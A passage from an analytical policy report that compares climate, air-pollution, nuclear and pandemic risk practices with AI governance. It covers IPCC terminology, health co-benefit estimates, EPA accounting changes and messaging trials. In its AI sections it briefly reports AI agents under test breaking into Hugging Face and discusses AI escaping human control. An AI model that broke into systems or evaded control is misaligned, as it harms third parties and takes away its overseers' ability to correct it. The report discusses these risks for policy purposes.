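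The change also affects the 2-metre case for sea level. The IPCC based that case on very fast ice loss under SSP5-8.5, whose emissions now look implausible. Planners need to know how fast ice could be lost under the new high scenario, and the IPCC will have to work that out for its next report.

### Should the IPCC stop saying "low likelihood"?

Several governments had asked for a special report on tipping points in the seventh assessment. The IPCC instead gave the subject a chapter, its first on abrupt changes and high-impact events. In November 2025, days before the authors first met, scientists gathered in Paris to agree on terms, though their advice does not bind the IPCC.

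The sixth assessment used the term "low-likelihood, high-impact outcome". Its definition covers events whose probability is "low or not well known", but the name leaves out the events whose probability is not well known. Participants in Paris objected that readers would think the IPCC had assessed the probability and found it low, when often nobody had been able to assess it. They proposed "High Impact Potential" events, whose probability is not well known but whose effects would be severe over large areas. They left open whether that meant "regional to global" or "large" scales. Some had preferred "plausible", but others thought it sounded weak in English.

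They also revised the definition of abrupt change. The old definition compared a change with the system's usual pace of change in the past, which researchers may not know. Under the new definition, a change is abrupt when the system's response speeds up out of proportion to whatever is driving it.

The new name for high-impact events avoids the false reassurance that they are all improbable, but it can hide differences in how much scientists know about their likelihood. Suppose scientists are fairly sure that one event has less than a 1% chance of happening this century, and have no idea about another. Both sound improbable under the old term, and both could sound uncertain under the new one. A minister dividing a budget needs to be able to tell them apart. Report authors could add a likelihood term wherever they have one and say plainly where they don't. When the workshop discussed how to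 talk to the public, "How likely are they to happen?" was among the big unanswered questions.

Participants also doubted how much talk of tipping points helps people already suffering from climate change. Speakers from several regions said that officials found tipping points too abstract and distant to use, while storms, floods and heatwaves got plenty of attention. One warned that opponents of climate policy in central and eastern Europe could exploit talk of a collapse in Atlantic currents, because it would cool the region. Most participants held up yellow cards, meaning "some agreement", when asked whether talk of tipping points distracts people or makes them fatalistic.

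### Describing a disaster without a probability

One of the workshop's main recommendations was to use storylines, which are descriptions of how an event could unfold and what would follow, with no probability attached. The 2021 account of a 2-metre rise was a storyline. The participants suggested others, such as a world in which the Amazon rainforest has died back or the Atlantic currents have collapsed. They wanted each storyline to cover the physical change, its effects on local weather, the resulting effects on harvests and cities, and what people could do in response.

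Storylines can show extreme outcomes that averages hide. Suppose nineteen climate models show a region warming by 3°C, and in the twentieth the Atlantic currents collapse and the region cools by 8°C. The average is a warming of about 2.5°C, which gives no sign of the collapse. An official who reads the twentieth result as a storyline can ask whether the region's farms and heating systems would cope.

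For the same reason, a storyline can't be used to calculate expected annual loss. It is better suited to stress tests, such as checking London's defences against an extreme rise in sea level, than to deciding how to divide money between malaria and sea walls. Authors also choose which disasters get a storyline, and a vivid account can make an event seem more probable than it is. The workshop wanted storylines to rest on published evidence, so the first filter applies again, because the most extreme outcomes often have the fewest papers.

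The seventh assessment's timetable affects how many such papers it can include. In 2024 and 2025, governments repeatedly failed to agree on when to finish the three volumes. Many, including the European Union and small island states, wanted them in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others, including India and Saudi Arabia, argued that a faster schedule would leave too little time for research and reviewers from developing countries. If the volumes come late, governments will have to rely on the previous assessment for that review. But an early deadline could exclude new work on ice sheets and collapsing ecosystems, as the deadline for the 2007 report excluded the first rough estimates of rapid ice loss.

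## Do cleaner air and better health strengthen the case for cutting emissions?

Cleaner air considerably strengthens the case for cutting emissions, especially in heavily polluted countries, even if nobody knows how likely the worst climate outcomes are. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels mixes through the whole atmosphere and keeps warming it for centuries. Most of the fine particles that form from the same smoke, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across, fall to the ground or wash out in rain within days, so they mainly harm people in the same region. When a power plant burns less coal, people nearby soon breathe cleaner air. The opposite happened in Germany when coal replaced nuclear reactors.

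Cleaner air is a co-benefit of cutting emissions, meaning a benefit other than reduced warming. It gives a government less reason to wait for others to act. A country with 1% of the world's emissions pays the full cost of its own cuts and shares the climate benefit with everyone else, but it keeps most of the health benefit from cleaner air. Moutet, Bernard and colleagues (2025) reviewed 58 studies in *The public health co-benefits of strategies consistent with net-zero emissions* and found that national plans would bring substantial local gains whatever neighbouring countries did. The median plan would lower deaths from all causes by about 1.5%, or about 15,000 deaths a year in a country where a million people die annually.

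The middle half of the estimates ran from about 0.6% to 3.6%. They differ partly because researchers made different assumptions about what would happen without the plan. A plan prevents more deaths if pollution would otherwise have grown than if it would have fallen anyway.

### From smoke to deaths

Researchers can't identify the individuals saved by cleaner air, so they estimate the number with a chain of models. *Global climate justice and the future of air quality co-benefits* (Scovronick, Shiwang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model of the world's energy use, which projects how much fuel each of 32 regions will burn and what pollutants will result. It then distributes those emissions across a map. A second model simulates, hour by hour, how the pollutants travel on the wind, react to form particles and wash out in the rain. This gives an average concentration of fine particles for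 each country.

The last step turns concentrations into deaths. It uses the relative risk (RR), which is the death rate from a disease at a given pollution level divided by the rate in clean air:

Attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

Deaths from pollution = attributable fraction × death rate × population

Suppose 10 million people live in a polluted region where strokes kill 200 in every 100,000 each year, or 20,000 people. If the relative risk is 1.4, the attributable fraction is 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29%, and pollution accounts for roughly 5,700 of the deaths. If cleaner air lowers the relative risk to 1.25, the fraction falls to 20% and deaths from pollution fall to 4,000, preventing about 1,700 deaths a year.

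Radiation compensation schemes use the same formula, which they call "probability of causation". They have to decide which patients to pay, whereas an air-quality analyst needs only the total.

Scovronick and colleagues repeated the calculation for five diseases, each age group and 169 countries. Their map squares are over 200 kilometres across, too coarse to show which neighbourhoods have the worst air. They also left out ozone and non-fatal illness; including them would probably have raised the estimated benefits. When they tried a different curve for the relative risks, the overall pattern stayed the same.

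### Who gets the cleaner air?

Scovronick and colleagues compared two ways of keeping warming to 2°C with a simulated future that has no climate policy and warms by about 3.6°C by 2100. On the cheapest path, every country puts the same price on a tonne of carbon dioxide, so companies cut emissions wherever it costs least, which is often in poorer countries. On the other path, each country's carbon price is proportional to its income, so rich countries make more of the cuts.

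Both paths prevent more than 13.5 million deaths from air pollution between 2020 and 2050. But the second prevents nearly 4 million fewer than the first, which is the cheapest, and almost all of those additional deaths occur in low- and lower-middle-income countries. In India, the first path lowers the concentration of fine particles in 2050 by 16.5 micrograms per cubic metre, and the second by 11.1. The United States does slightly better on the second path, with a reduction of 0.7 instead of 0.5, but its air is already fairly clean.

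An arrangement meant to be fair to poorer countries would therefore leave their people breathing dirtier air, but it would also save those countries money that they could spend on pollution controls. Scovronick and colleagues tested this option as a third path. Rich countries still make more of the carbon cuts, while poorer countries install equipment such as scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from chimney gases, until their air is as clean as on the cheapest path. For almost all of the poorer countries, the money saved by making fewer carbon cuts more than covers the cost of the controls. This path had the best overall result of the three.

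Without the added controls, the choice depends on how much more an extra dollar is assumed to help poorer people. In the main calculation, it does about 30 times as much good for someone living on $1,000 a year as for someone on $10,000, and the first two paths differ in total well-being by only about 4%. Giving more weight than this to poorer people's dollars favours the path on which rich countries do more, while giving less favours the cheapest path. Most poorer countries would be better off if rich countries did more, but India would gain so much from cleaner air on the cheapest path that it would do better there, even though it would pay more for carbon cuts.

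The third path requires poorer countries to pass and enforce much stricter pollution rules, and a lighter carbon target does not make that more likely. Rich countries could instead pay poorer ones to make the deeper cuts, which would combine the cleaner air of the cheapest path with a fairer division of the cost. Scovronick and colleagues did not model such payments, but they note that a global scheme would need far larger transfers than governments are now considering. The adaptation and disaster funds are already struggling to raise much smaller sums.

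### The estimate of $15 for every dollar

In Moutet's review, 11 of the 13 studies that compared health gains with policy costs found that the gains were larger. *Hidden assets* (September 2026), a report by the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, estimates that a package of 25 measures would return $15 for every dollar invested, with regional returns ranging from $3 to $26. The Coalition is a partnership of governments and organisations based at the UN Environment Programme. The package would prevent 144 million premature deaths by 2050 and cut carbon dioxide emissions by about half.

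The $15 is the average return on all 25 measures, not on cutting carbon alone. Only four are long-term climate measures. The other 21, which include changes to household cooking and waste disposal, aim at clean air and near-term warming. Because the figure is an average, the next dollar spent on any one measure could return much more or much less.

The estimate of 144 million deaths averages nearly 6 million a year from 2026 to 2050. All air pollution, indoors and outdoors, now kills about 8.1 million people a year, according to a figure that Scovronick and colleagues cite. The estimate therefore seems to depend on very fast action, a toll that would otherwise grow, or both. The coalition itself lists weak enforcement, lack of finance and poor coordination between ministries as the usual reasons proven measures spread more slowly than models predict.

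### Filters can clean the air without cutting carbon

If a government's only goal is to reduce the harm air pollution does to health, fitting coal plants with filters and scrubbers is cheaper than closing them. Suppose pollution from one plant kills 100 people a year. Filters and scrubbers would prevent 90 of those deaths for $50 million a year, while replacing the plant with wind power and storage would prevent all 100 for $120 million a year.

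| | Cost per year | Deaths prevented per year | Carbon dioxide avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and scrubbers | $50 million | 90 | none |
| Replacing the plant | $120 million | 100 | 4 million tonnes |

Replacement costs $1.2 million per death prevented compared with doing nothing. It costs $70 million more than filters and prevents ten more deaths, or $7 million for each additional death prevented. In the United States, where the Department of Transportation values a prevented death at $14.2 million, the health benefit alone would still justify replacement. In a country that uses $1 million, preventing ten more deaths justifies only $10 million of the extra cost. The climate benefit would have to justify the other $60 million, or $15 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

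Studies that compare climate policy with a future of uncontrolled pollution credit it with saving some lives that filters could have saved for less money. As countries clean their air by other means, cutting carbon brings a smaller health benefit, and the case for it depends more on the warming avoided, including the lower chance of extreme warming. But filters don't remove all the pollution from burning fuel, and governments have to make sure that plant owners keep running them.

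### Less sulphur also means less cooling

Sulphur dioxide from coal forms sulphate particles, which reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter. By 2019, particles from human activity were offsetting about 0.4°C of the warming from greenhouse gases, so removing them raises temperatures.

China began a major effort to clean its air in the early 2010s, and East Asia's sulphur dioxide emissions have since fallen by about 75%, or 20 million tonnes a year. *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration* (Samset, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effect on global temperature with eight climate models. Each model was run ten times with high emissions and ten times with a reduction of about this size. In the models, the reduction warmed the world by an average of 0.07°C, which corresponds to about 0.05°C a decade between 2010 and 2023.

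That is a large share of the recent acceleration in warming. The world warmed by about 0.18°C a decade from 1980 to 2009, and by about 0.25°C a decade from 2010 to 2023 after researchers filtered out natural swings. Samset and colleagues call their estimate an upper limit because it assumes the cleanup has already had its full effect. Results also differed between models. One warmed by 0.15°C and another cooled slightly, mainly because they differ in how particles affect clouds over the North Pacific.

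East Asia now has less than 10 million tonnes a year of sulphur dioxide left to remove, so its cleanup will probably add less to warming from now on. But particle pollution over India has grown, and much of the cleanup there is still to come.

Closing a coal plant or fitting it with a scrubber removes the cooling effect of its pollution, and most of the resulting warming appears within about two years. However, a plant with a scrubber keeps emitting carbon dioxide. Pollution controls in poorer countries therefore solve the health problem on the third path but do nothing to offset the lost cooling.

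Keeping the pollution for its cooling would be a poor solution. The particles last only days, so people would have to keep breathing them for as long as the carbon dioxide stayed in the air. Cutting methane is a better way to offset the lost cooling. Methane is a strong greenhouse gas that mostly breaks down within a couple of decades, so cuts slow warming fairly soon. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's package of 25 measures would cut methane emissions by 60% by 2050, and the coalition estimates that the full package would avoid 0.34°C of warming by then. That is almost five times the warming that Samset and colleagues attribute to East Asia's cleanup.

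### Do health arguments win support for climate policy?

Campaigners hope that people who care little about the climate in 2100 will support emission cuts to protect their children's health. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested this in two experiments with 1,675 Americans. Each person read one randomly chosen text that justified climate policy by lower climate risk, economic gains, stronger communities or better health. The researchers measured support for government policies and willingness to act personally. The alternatives to the climate risk argument had no statistically significant effect, even among people who doubted that climate change was serious.

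Bernauer and McGrath suggest that people have already heard so many competing claims that one more text changes little, and that political ideology matters more. They recommend that politicians keep climate risk as their main argument, because drawing attention to other benefits could weaken it. They also acknowledge that they may have missed a real effect. With a few hundred people reading each text, they could easily have missed a gain of several percentage points.

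A later experiment seemed to contradict them. In October 2020, researchers showed five pairs of short messages to each of about 7,500 adults in China, Germany, India, Britain and the United States. The messages varied at random in theme, scale and date, and in whether they described a threat or an opportunity. For each pair, people chose the message that made them more likely to support climate policy. They favoured health messages in every country except Germany, where the result was unclear. Messages about migration did badly everywhere.

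But Bernauer and McGrath measured whether a health message raised support, while the later researchers measured which of two messages people preferred. Most people could prefer the health message even if neither message changed anyone's support for a carbon tax. People in the later experiment could not reject both messages. They also favoured environmental messages in all five countries, so the result gives little reason to replace the traditional argument with one about health.

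In September and October 2025, the Climate Opinion Research Exchange surveyed more than 30,000 people in Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa for Wellcome, a British health charity. Like Bernauer and McGrath, it gave each participant one randomly chosen message, according to AcademicJobs' *The Transformative Power of Climate-Health Messaging in South Africa*. The Mail & Guardian's *Linking climate change to health doubles support for public action* (2026) reports that health messages were twice as effective as traditional environmental ones.

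The headline is misleading because support did not double. It is based on the number of attitudes each message shifted, which AcademicJobs, a careers site, reports as an average of 10 for health messages and 5.25 for others. This count depends on the threshold for a detectable shift. Suppose the threshold is three points. If one message moves ten attitudes by 3.1 points, and another moves five by 3.1 and five by 2.9, the first counts as twice as effective although its average effect is only about 3% larger. The trial is still good evidence that health messages can change opinions, and it covers countries that earlier experiments had mostly neglected.

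Another recent study, by the Rockefeller Foundation and the Potential Energy Coalition, covered 83,971 adults in six rich countries. BriefGlance's *Rockefeller-Backed Study Reveals Climate Messaging Strategies That Resonate Across G7* reports that messages about pollution, health and household costs raised support by more than 10 percentage points. When people also saw opposing messages, the climate side won 57% of the time. Bernauer and McGrath had called for tests with opposing messages, which are closer to real politics. However, both organisations promote climate action, and the result combines three topics, so it does not isolate the effect of health.

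The newer trials make it likely that health arguments help somewhat, but none shows that the effect lasts, or that it persists once voters learn what a policy will cost them.

### When the official accounts leave out health

In the United States, official assessments of emissions rules recently stopped counting the value of cleaner air. According to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided in January 2026 to stop putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone in everything its air office proposes, including the repeal of greenhouse gas limits for power plants.

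EPA first applied the policy to new limits for gas turbines, where it probably mattered little. EPA (2026) expected only three of the 44 new turbines each year to face higher costs. Its yearly estimates for nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles, add up to between a 765-ton cut and a 220-ton increase by 2032. It estimated that companies would save $34 million to $87 million overall, but did not put a dollar value on the health effects.

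The power plant repeal, which EPA completed in September 2026, is a much larger matter. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), an analysis from an environmental economics think tank, estimates that the lost health benefits are worth more than twice what EPA expects companies to save. If those figures are right, the repeal looks like a net loss once health is included, even without counting climate effects. The analysis also estimates that this repeal, together with finished and proposed rollbacks for cars, would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050.

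Among other reasons for the change, EPA argued that its past estimates had given the public a "false sense of precision", particularly now that the air is cleaner and the effects of further cuts are harder to measure. In Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, economists reply that the agency had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, with the support of outside reviewers. They add that EPA still puts dollar figures on costs, which are also uncertain. In the turbine analysis, EPA gave costs to three significant figures while acknowledging that some were probably too high.

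Uncertainty also matters less when the benefits far exceed the costs. In 2024 EPA estimated that a tighter limit on fine particles would bring net benefits of $22 billion to $46 billion in 2032, at a cost of $590 million, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). Even if the true benefits were a tenth of the lowest estimate, they would be more than three times the cost.

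EPA's objection to its own "benefit-per-ton" method is stronger, because the method multiplies each ton of pollution avoided by a national average value, although a ton released upwind of a large city harms far more people than one released in a desert. But EPA describes the method as a shortcut for cases where full air-quality modelling is not feasible, so the obvious remedy is full modelling for important rules.

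EPA also questioned whether to count benefits in places where the air already meets national standards. Resources for the Future answers that a standard is a policy judgement and that people whose air meets it still face some risk. When EPA tightened the fine-particle limit in 2024, it wrote that the evidence continued to support a linear relationship between exposure and deaths, with no safe threshold, although the relationship was more uncertain at the lowest levels. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced much the same argument about radiation and kept its linear model, along with a dollar value for each unit of dose avoided.

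EPA's last complaint matters most for climate policy. Reductions in fine particles and ozone had accounted for most of the measured benefits of many air rules, including rules aimed at other pollutants. The economists at Resources for the Future see nothing wrong with that, because they think an analysis should count every effect of a rule, including harmful side effects. For example, Congress set a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour in 1974 to save fuel. The limit also reduced road deaths, which counts as a benefit even though the law had a different purpose.

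*Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026), an essay in The Regulatory Review, argues that EPA used to exaggerate the benefits of reducing fine particles, but that the new policy of removing them from the calculation altogether is no solution.

It is unclear how many decisions the change will alter. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, told Axios that the agency had mostly used these figures to win public and political support for its rules, so he expected it to issue the same rules with one less argument against them. Bryan Hubbell, who worked at EPA for 27 years and is now at Resources for the Future, said the change has no direct effect on the legality of national air standards, but he thought it would be harder to tell the public what a standard means for their health. EPA says it will resume the estimates when its models are good enough,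 but has not said when.

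## Is AI enough like these cases for their lessons to apply?

AI policymakers can learn a good deal from how institutions behaved in the three older fields, but they can reuse very few of the numbers. The table compares AI with those fields on points that affect how a government might balance chronic harms against tail risks.

| | Nuclear power | Pandemics | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
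| Do the chronic harm and the tail risk have one source? | Yes, reactors | Mostly not | Yes, greenhouse gases | Sometimes |
| Is there a record for estimating frequency? | Three serious accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | Several pandemics in three centuries | Measured warming, but none as extreme as the worst cases | Many smaller incidents, no catastrophe |
| How fast could the danger grow? | Hours in an accident | Weeks | Mostly decades | Months, perhaps less |
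| Who holds the data? | Owners and regulators | Governments and laboratories | Mostly the public | Mostly developers |
| Can the loss be reversed? | Partly, over decades | Largely, apart from the deaths | Mostly not for centuries | Depends on the harm |

If AI's chronic harms and tail risks share a source, one measure may reduce both, as with coal. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023) compares growing AI capabilities to greenhouse gases because both contribute to a wide range of harms. The comparison fits deepfakes and automated crime, which get worse as systems improve, but not the Dutch tax scandal, where crude software did the damage. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes another link, in which today's systems make other catastrophes more likely or more severe. For example, AI-written falsehoods could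 make a pandemic harder to contain.

Researchers record AI's lesser failures in the AI Incident Database. But the database draws on news reports, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), so it covers only what journalists notice. Outsiders also depend on the companies for most details about AI's risks, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). By contrast, anyone can compare a sea-level forecast with public measurements.

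An agency can switch off a biased algorithm and compensate the people it harmed, but a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't take back the copies. If an AI system escaped human control completely, there might be nobody left who could correct the mistake.

### What people infer from climate change

A 2026 essay in Resources, a magazine on energy and the environment, applies Weitzman's reasoning about fat tails to AI, which it calls "climate change on steroids". The possible damage is global and irreversible in both cases, but with AI it could come within years. The author doesn't know how likely a catastrophe is but argues that even a small chance justifies action. Since no company has an incentive to slow down alone, the author concludes that legislators should start writing rules immediately. The author also recommends that they plan for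 lost jobs, as researchers have proposed for coal towns.

Weitzman's mathematics only partly supports this. The tail in his model depends on observations and prior knowledge. Nobody has observed what an AI more capable than people at everything would do to the economy, so the tail would depend entirely on prior knowledge, which is what people disagree about. Weitzman also had no answer for cases where the remedy could itself be catastrophic. This is a bigger problem for proposals to put all advanced AI under one authority than for the essay, which asks for fairly ordinary legislation.

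*Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), written by a climate campaigner, focuses more on the movement's mistakes. Campaigners let people come to see the 1.5°C target as a cliff edge, so when 2024 became the first full year above it, they had to explain that they had not lost. The campaigner fears that arguments over when "artificial general intelligence" will arrive could have the same effect. Second Thoughts also doubts that most AI harms have a sharp threshold, but makes an exception for the point at which AI could escape human control. Nobody knows where that point is. The lesson about not fixating on a sharp threshold therefore applies better to job losses and fraud than to loss of control.

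The essay also argues that AI safety advocates should not treat adaptation as surrender, as climate campaigners once did. It cites GovAI researchers, who argue that controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible as more developers can build them. The essay says many climate campaigners dismissed China as an obstacle, yet China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. It concludes that AI safety advocates should not assume China will always be an adversary, though they should verify what it does.

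Its last warning is against waiting for a crisis. Hurricane Sandy and Pakistan's 2022 floods did not lead to changes in proportion to the problem. The campaigner expects the same of the July 2026 incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. For a crisis to bring change, there must also be a movement and ready-made ideas. The 1963 test ban fits this pattern, since it followed both protest and a crisis.

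The campaigner lists several ways AI differs from climate change. A handful of companies build the most advanced AI, while billions of people cause emissions, so AI might be easier to regulate. But AI's possible benefits, such as a cure for cancer, make restraint harder to argue for than it is with fossil fuels. AI safety also lacks a scientific consensus like the one climate researchers spent decades building.

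### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took time to spread. They accept nuclear power as an analogy for AI accidents, but not nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build weapons but not reactors, because a reactor accident mostly hurts the country that runs the plant and turns its public against the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see little reason for governments to compete by neglecting AI safety, though their argument excludes military AI. The analogy is weaker than it looks because accidents can also harm other countries. Chernobyl's fallout crossed Europe, and an AI agent with internet access can do damage abroad within minutes.

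Their main objection is to basing policy on the probability of an AI catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, examines how a forecaster might justify such a number. An insurer can use past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is much like losing control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts because the physics is the same. Without similar events or a reliable model, a forecaster has only personal judgement.

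Those judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median estimate was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%. Suppose a government spent $400 billion over ten years on preventing extinction by AI, and valued lives as cautiously as Shulman and Thornley did. If the risk were spread evenly up to 2100, the programme would have to remove about 9% of the decade's risk to break even at the AI experts' median, and about 70% at the forecasters' median.

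A good track record does not show whom to believe about rare disasters, because a forecaster can greatly exaggerate the probability of such events and still look excellent. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of showing that the other forecaster is better.

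They add that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

These are good reasons not to trust a figure such as 3%, but they don't show that the risk is small. An official who spends nothing on it is also guessing how large the risk is. The forecasts date from 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely on resilience instead, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Many of their proposals, including early-warning systems, mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, would be useful however AI develops. They also favour making powerful models widely available, so that defenders have them and no company becomes too dominant, but they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.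 A government deciding whether to allow open models therefore still has to judge how likely that danger is, even if it doesn't put a number on it.

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view that jobs would change slowly, but not their view of safety. He argued that AI develops abilities its makers don't foresee, which can justify governments keeping dangerous products off the market. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan replied that controls on nuclear weapons worked, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent, and that restrictions would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months. They would instead put the effort into screening orders for synthetic DNA and finding security flaws in hospitals and power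 grids.

A few months could still be valuable if defenders used them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience also has a political weakness, because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies and governments have been slow to provide either. The history of pandemic preparedness suggests this concern is justified.

### How quickly is AI improving?

One measure of AI's progress is the length of the programming tasks it can complete, based on how long they would take a person. GPT-4 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2023, GPT-5 three-hour tasks in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve-hour tasks in February 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Task length therefore doubled roughly every five months. At this rate, if a law took two years to pass, AI would be able to complete tasks about 30 times as long by the time the law took effect.

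Progress has probably sped up since. In November, the non-profit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. The evidence that development sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

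In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but people and organisations to adapt more slowly. They also see a growing gap in capability between tasks with a checkable answer and open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which is sensible because such results can go out of date within months.

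Slow adoption would give workers time to adjust. It offers less protection against misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change how it works. An AI company doesn't have to wait either, because it can use a new model in its own research immediately.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on attention, from three online experiments run in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain. Participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI's existential risk, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one newspaper's style so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.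 Participants then judged what outcomes AI could cause, how likely they were within ten years and how serious they would be.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected views of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
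|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction in the table, narrowly missed significance. There was no such fall in the larger third experiment. Overall, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

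The participants came from an online survey panel balanced for gender and ideology, and they read only a few headlines. Years of news coverage could have a different effect. People can also rate both dangers highly because a rating doesn't require them to give anything up. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

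The experiments did not measure budgets or legislation. To find out whether concern about extinction displaced other work in those areas, researchers would have to trace grants, staff and bills, as others traced Ebola aid in Sierra Leone. American state legislators introduced about 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens, so they can deal with more than one AI problem at a time, but these counts do not show which bills they neglected.

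*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the surge of investment in AI, since ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry. It accepts that executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and recommend self-regulation instead.

Warnings of extinction may do too little to hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public campaigns, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health do raise concern. If so, people worried about catastrophe would have a reason to campaign on present harms, as opponents of nuclear testing did with fallout. But as with nuclear testing, that strategy could reduce the present harm and leave the larger danger in place.

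### Why the missing evidence matters most

The lack of an accident record, developers' control of the evidence and the speed of change most limit how well the older lessons apply to AI, and these problems make one another worse. Reactor engineers in 1975 also had almost no meltdowns to count, but they could test pumps and diesel generators, and a regulator could demand the results.

METR needed an invitation to examine Anthropic's internal data, which it did for 11 weeks. It also interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may be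 a good reason, but climate scientists never had it, because publishing sea-level data does not affect how fast the sea rises.

These terms were far better than those the US Public Health Service accepted in the 1950s, when it agreed not to warn uranium miners in exchange for access to the mines. METR could publish its main conclusions, report that Anthropic had removed evidence, and disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers still can't check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions about the pace of research.

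Even a complete record of AI accidents would soon be out of date. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 was a useful warning for Three Mile Island because the two plants had similar reactors that their owners expected to run for decades. A new AI model can have abilities that the previous one lacked, so a year without accidents from one model is weaker evidence about the safety of the next.

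## Which balancing practices could AI policy use?

AI policymakers could borrow six practices from climate, public health and nuclear policy. The table ranks them by how well AI meets the conditions that made each one work. Defences against catastrophes that also help in ordinary years rank highest, and numerical limits on catastrophic risk rank lowest.

| Rank | Practice | What it relied on in its first field | Does AI have it in 2026? |
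|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defences with everyday uses | Benefits that officials could measure every year | Yes, against cyberattack and disease |
| 2 | Learning from near misses | Compulsory reports and similar plants | Plenty of incidents, few compulsory reports |
| 3 | Standing expert assessment | Public data and slow change | Expert bodies, but not the public data |
| 4 | Triggers agreed in advance | A trusted measurement and an agency bound to act on it | Rough measurements, but companies can drop their own rules |
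| 5 | Compensation without proof of cause, pooled insurance | A known group of victims and many similar payers | Only for some harms |
| 6 | Numerical risk targets and safety cases | Failure rates of tested parts and a regulator with power to refuse | Mostly not |

The order could change if a law made companies share more of their data. That would help with every practice except the first, which depends least on that data.

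### Defences that also help in ordinary years

Some defences against AI-related catastrophes can justify most of their cost before any catastrophe happens, as a laboratory that tests for tuberculosis every day can before a pandemic. *AI Could Break Things; Let's Use It As a Wakeup Call*, an essay on AI policy, starts from the fear that somebody will use AI to create a pandemic virus. Such a virus would probably spread much as flu and COVID-19 do, so better ventilation, broad-spectrum vaccines and wastewater monitoring would help against both it and respiratory diseases that already kill hundreds of thousands of people a year.

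The essay applies the same reasoning to smaller harms. Phone companies could make it harder to fake a caller's number, which would stop some fraud whether or not AI wrote the script. Institutions could give people a quick way to appeal decisions, which would help the victims of biased officials as well as biased software.

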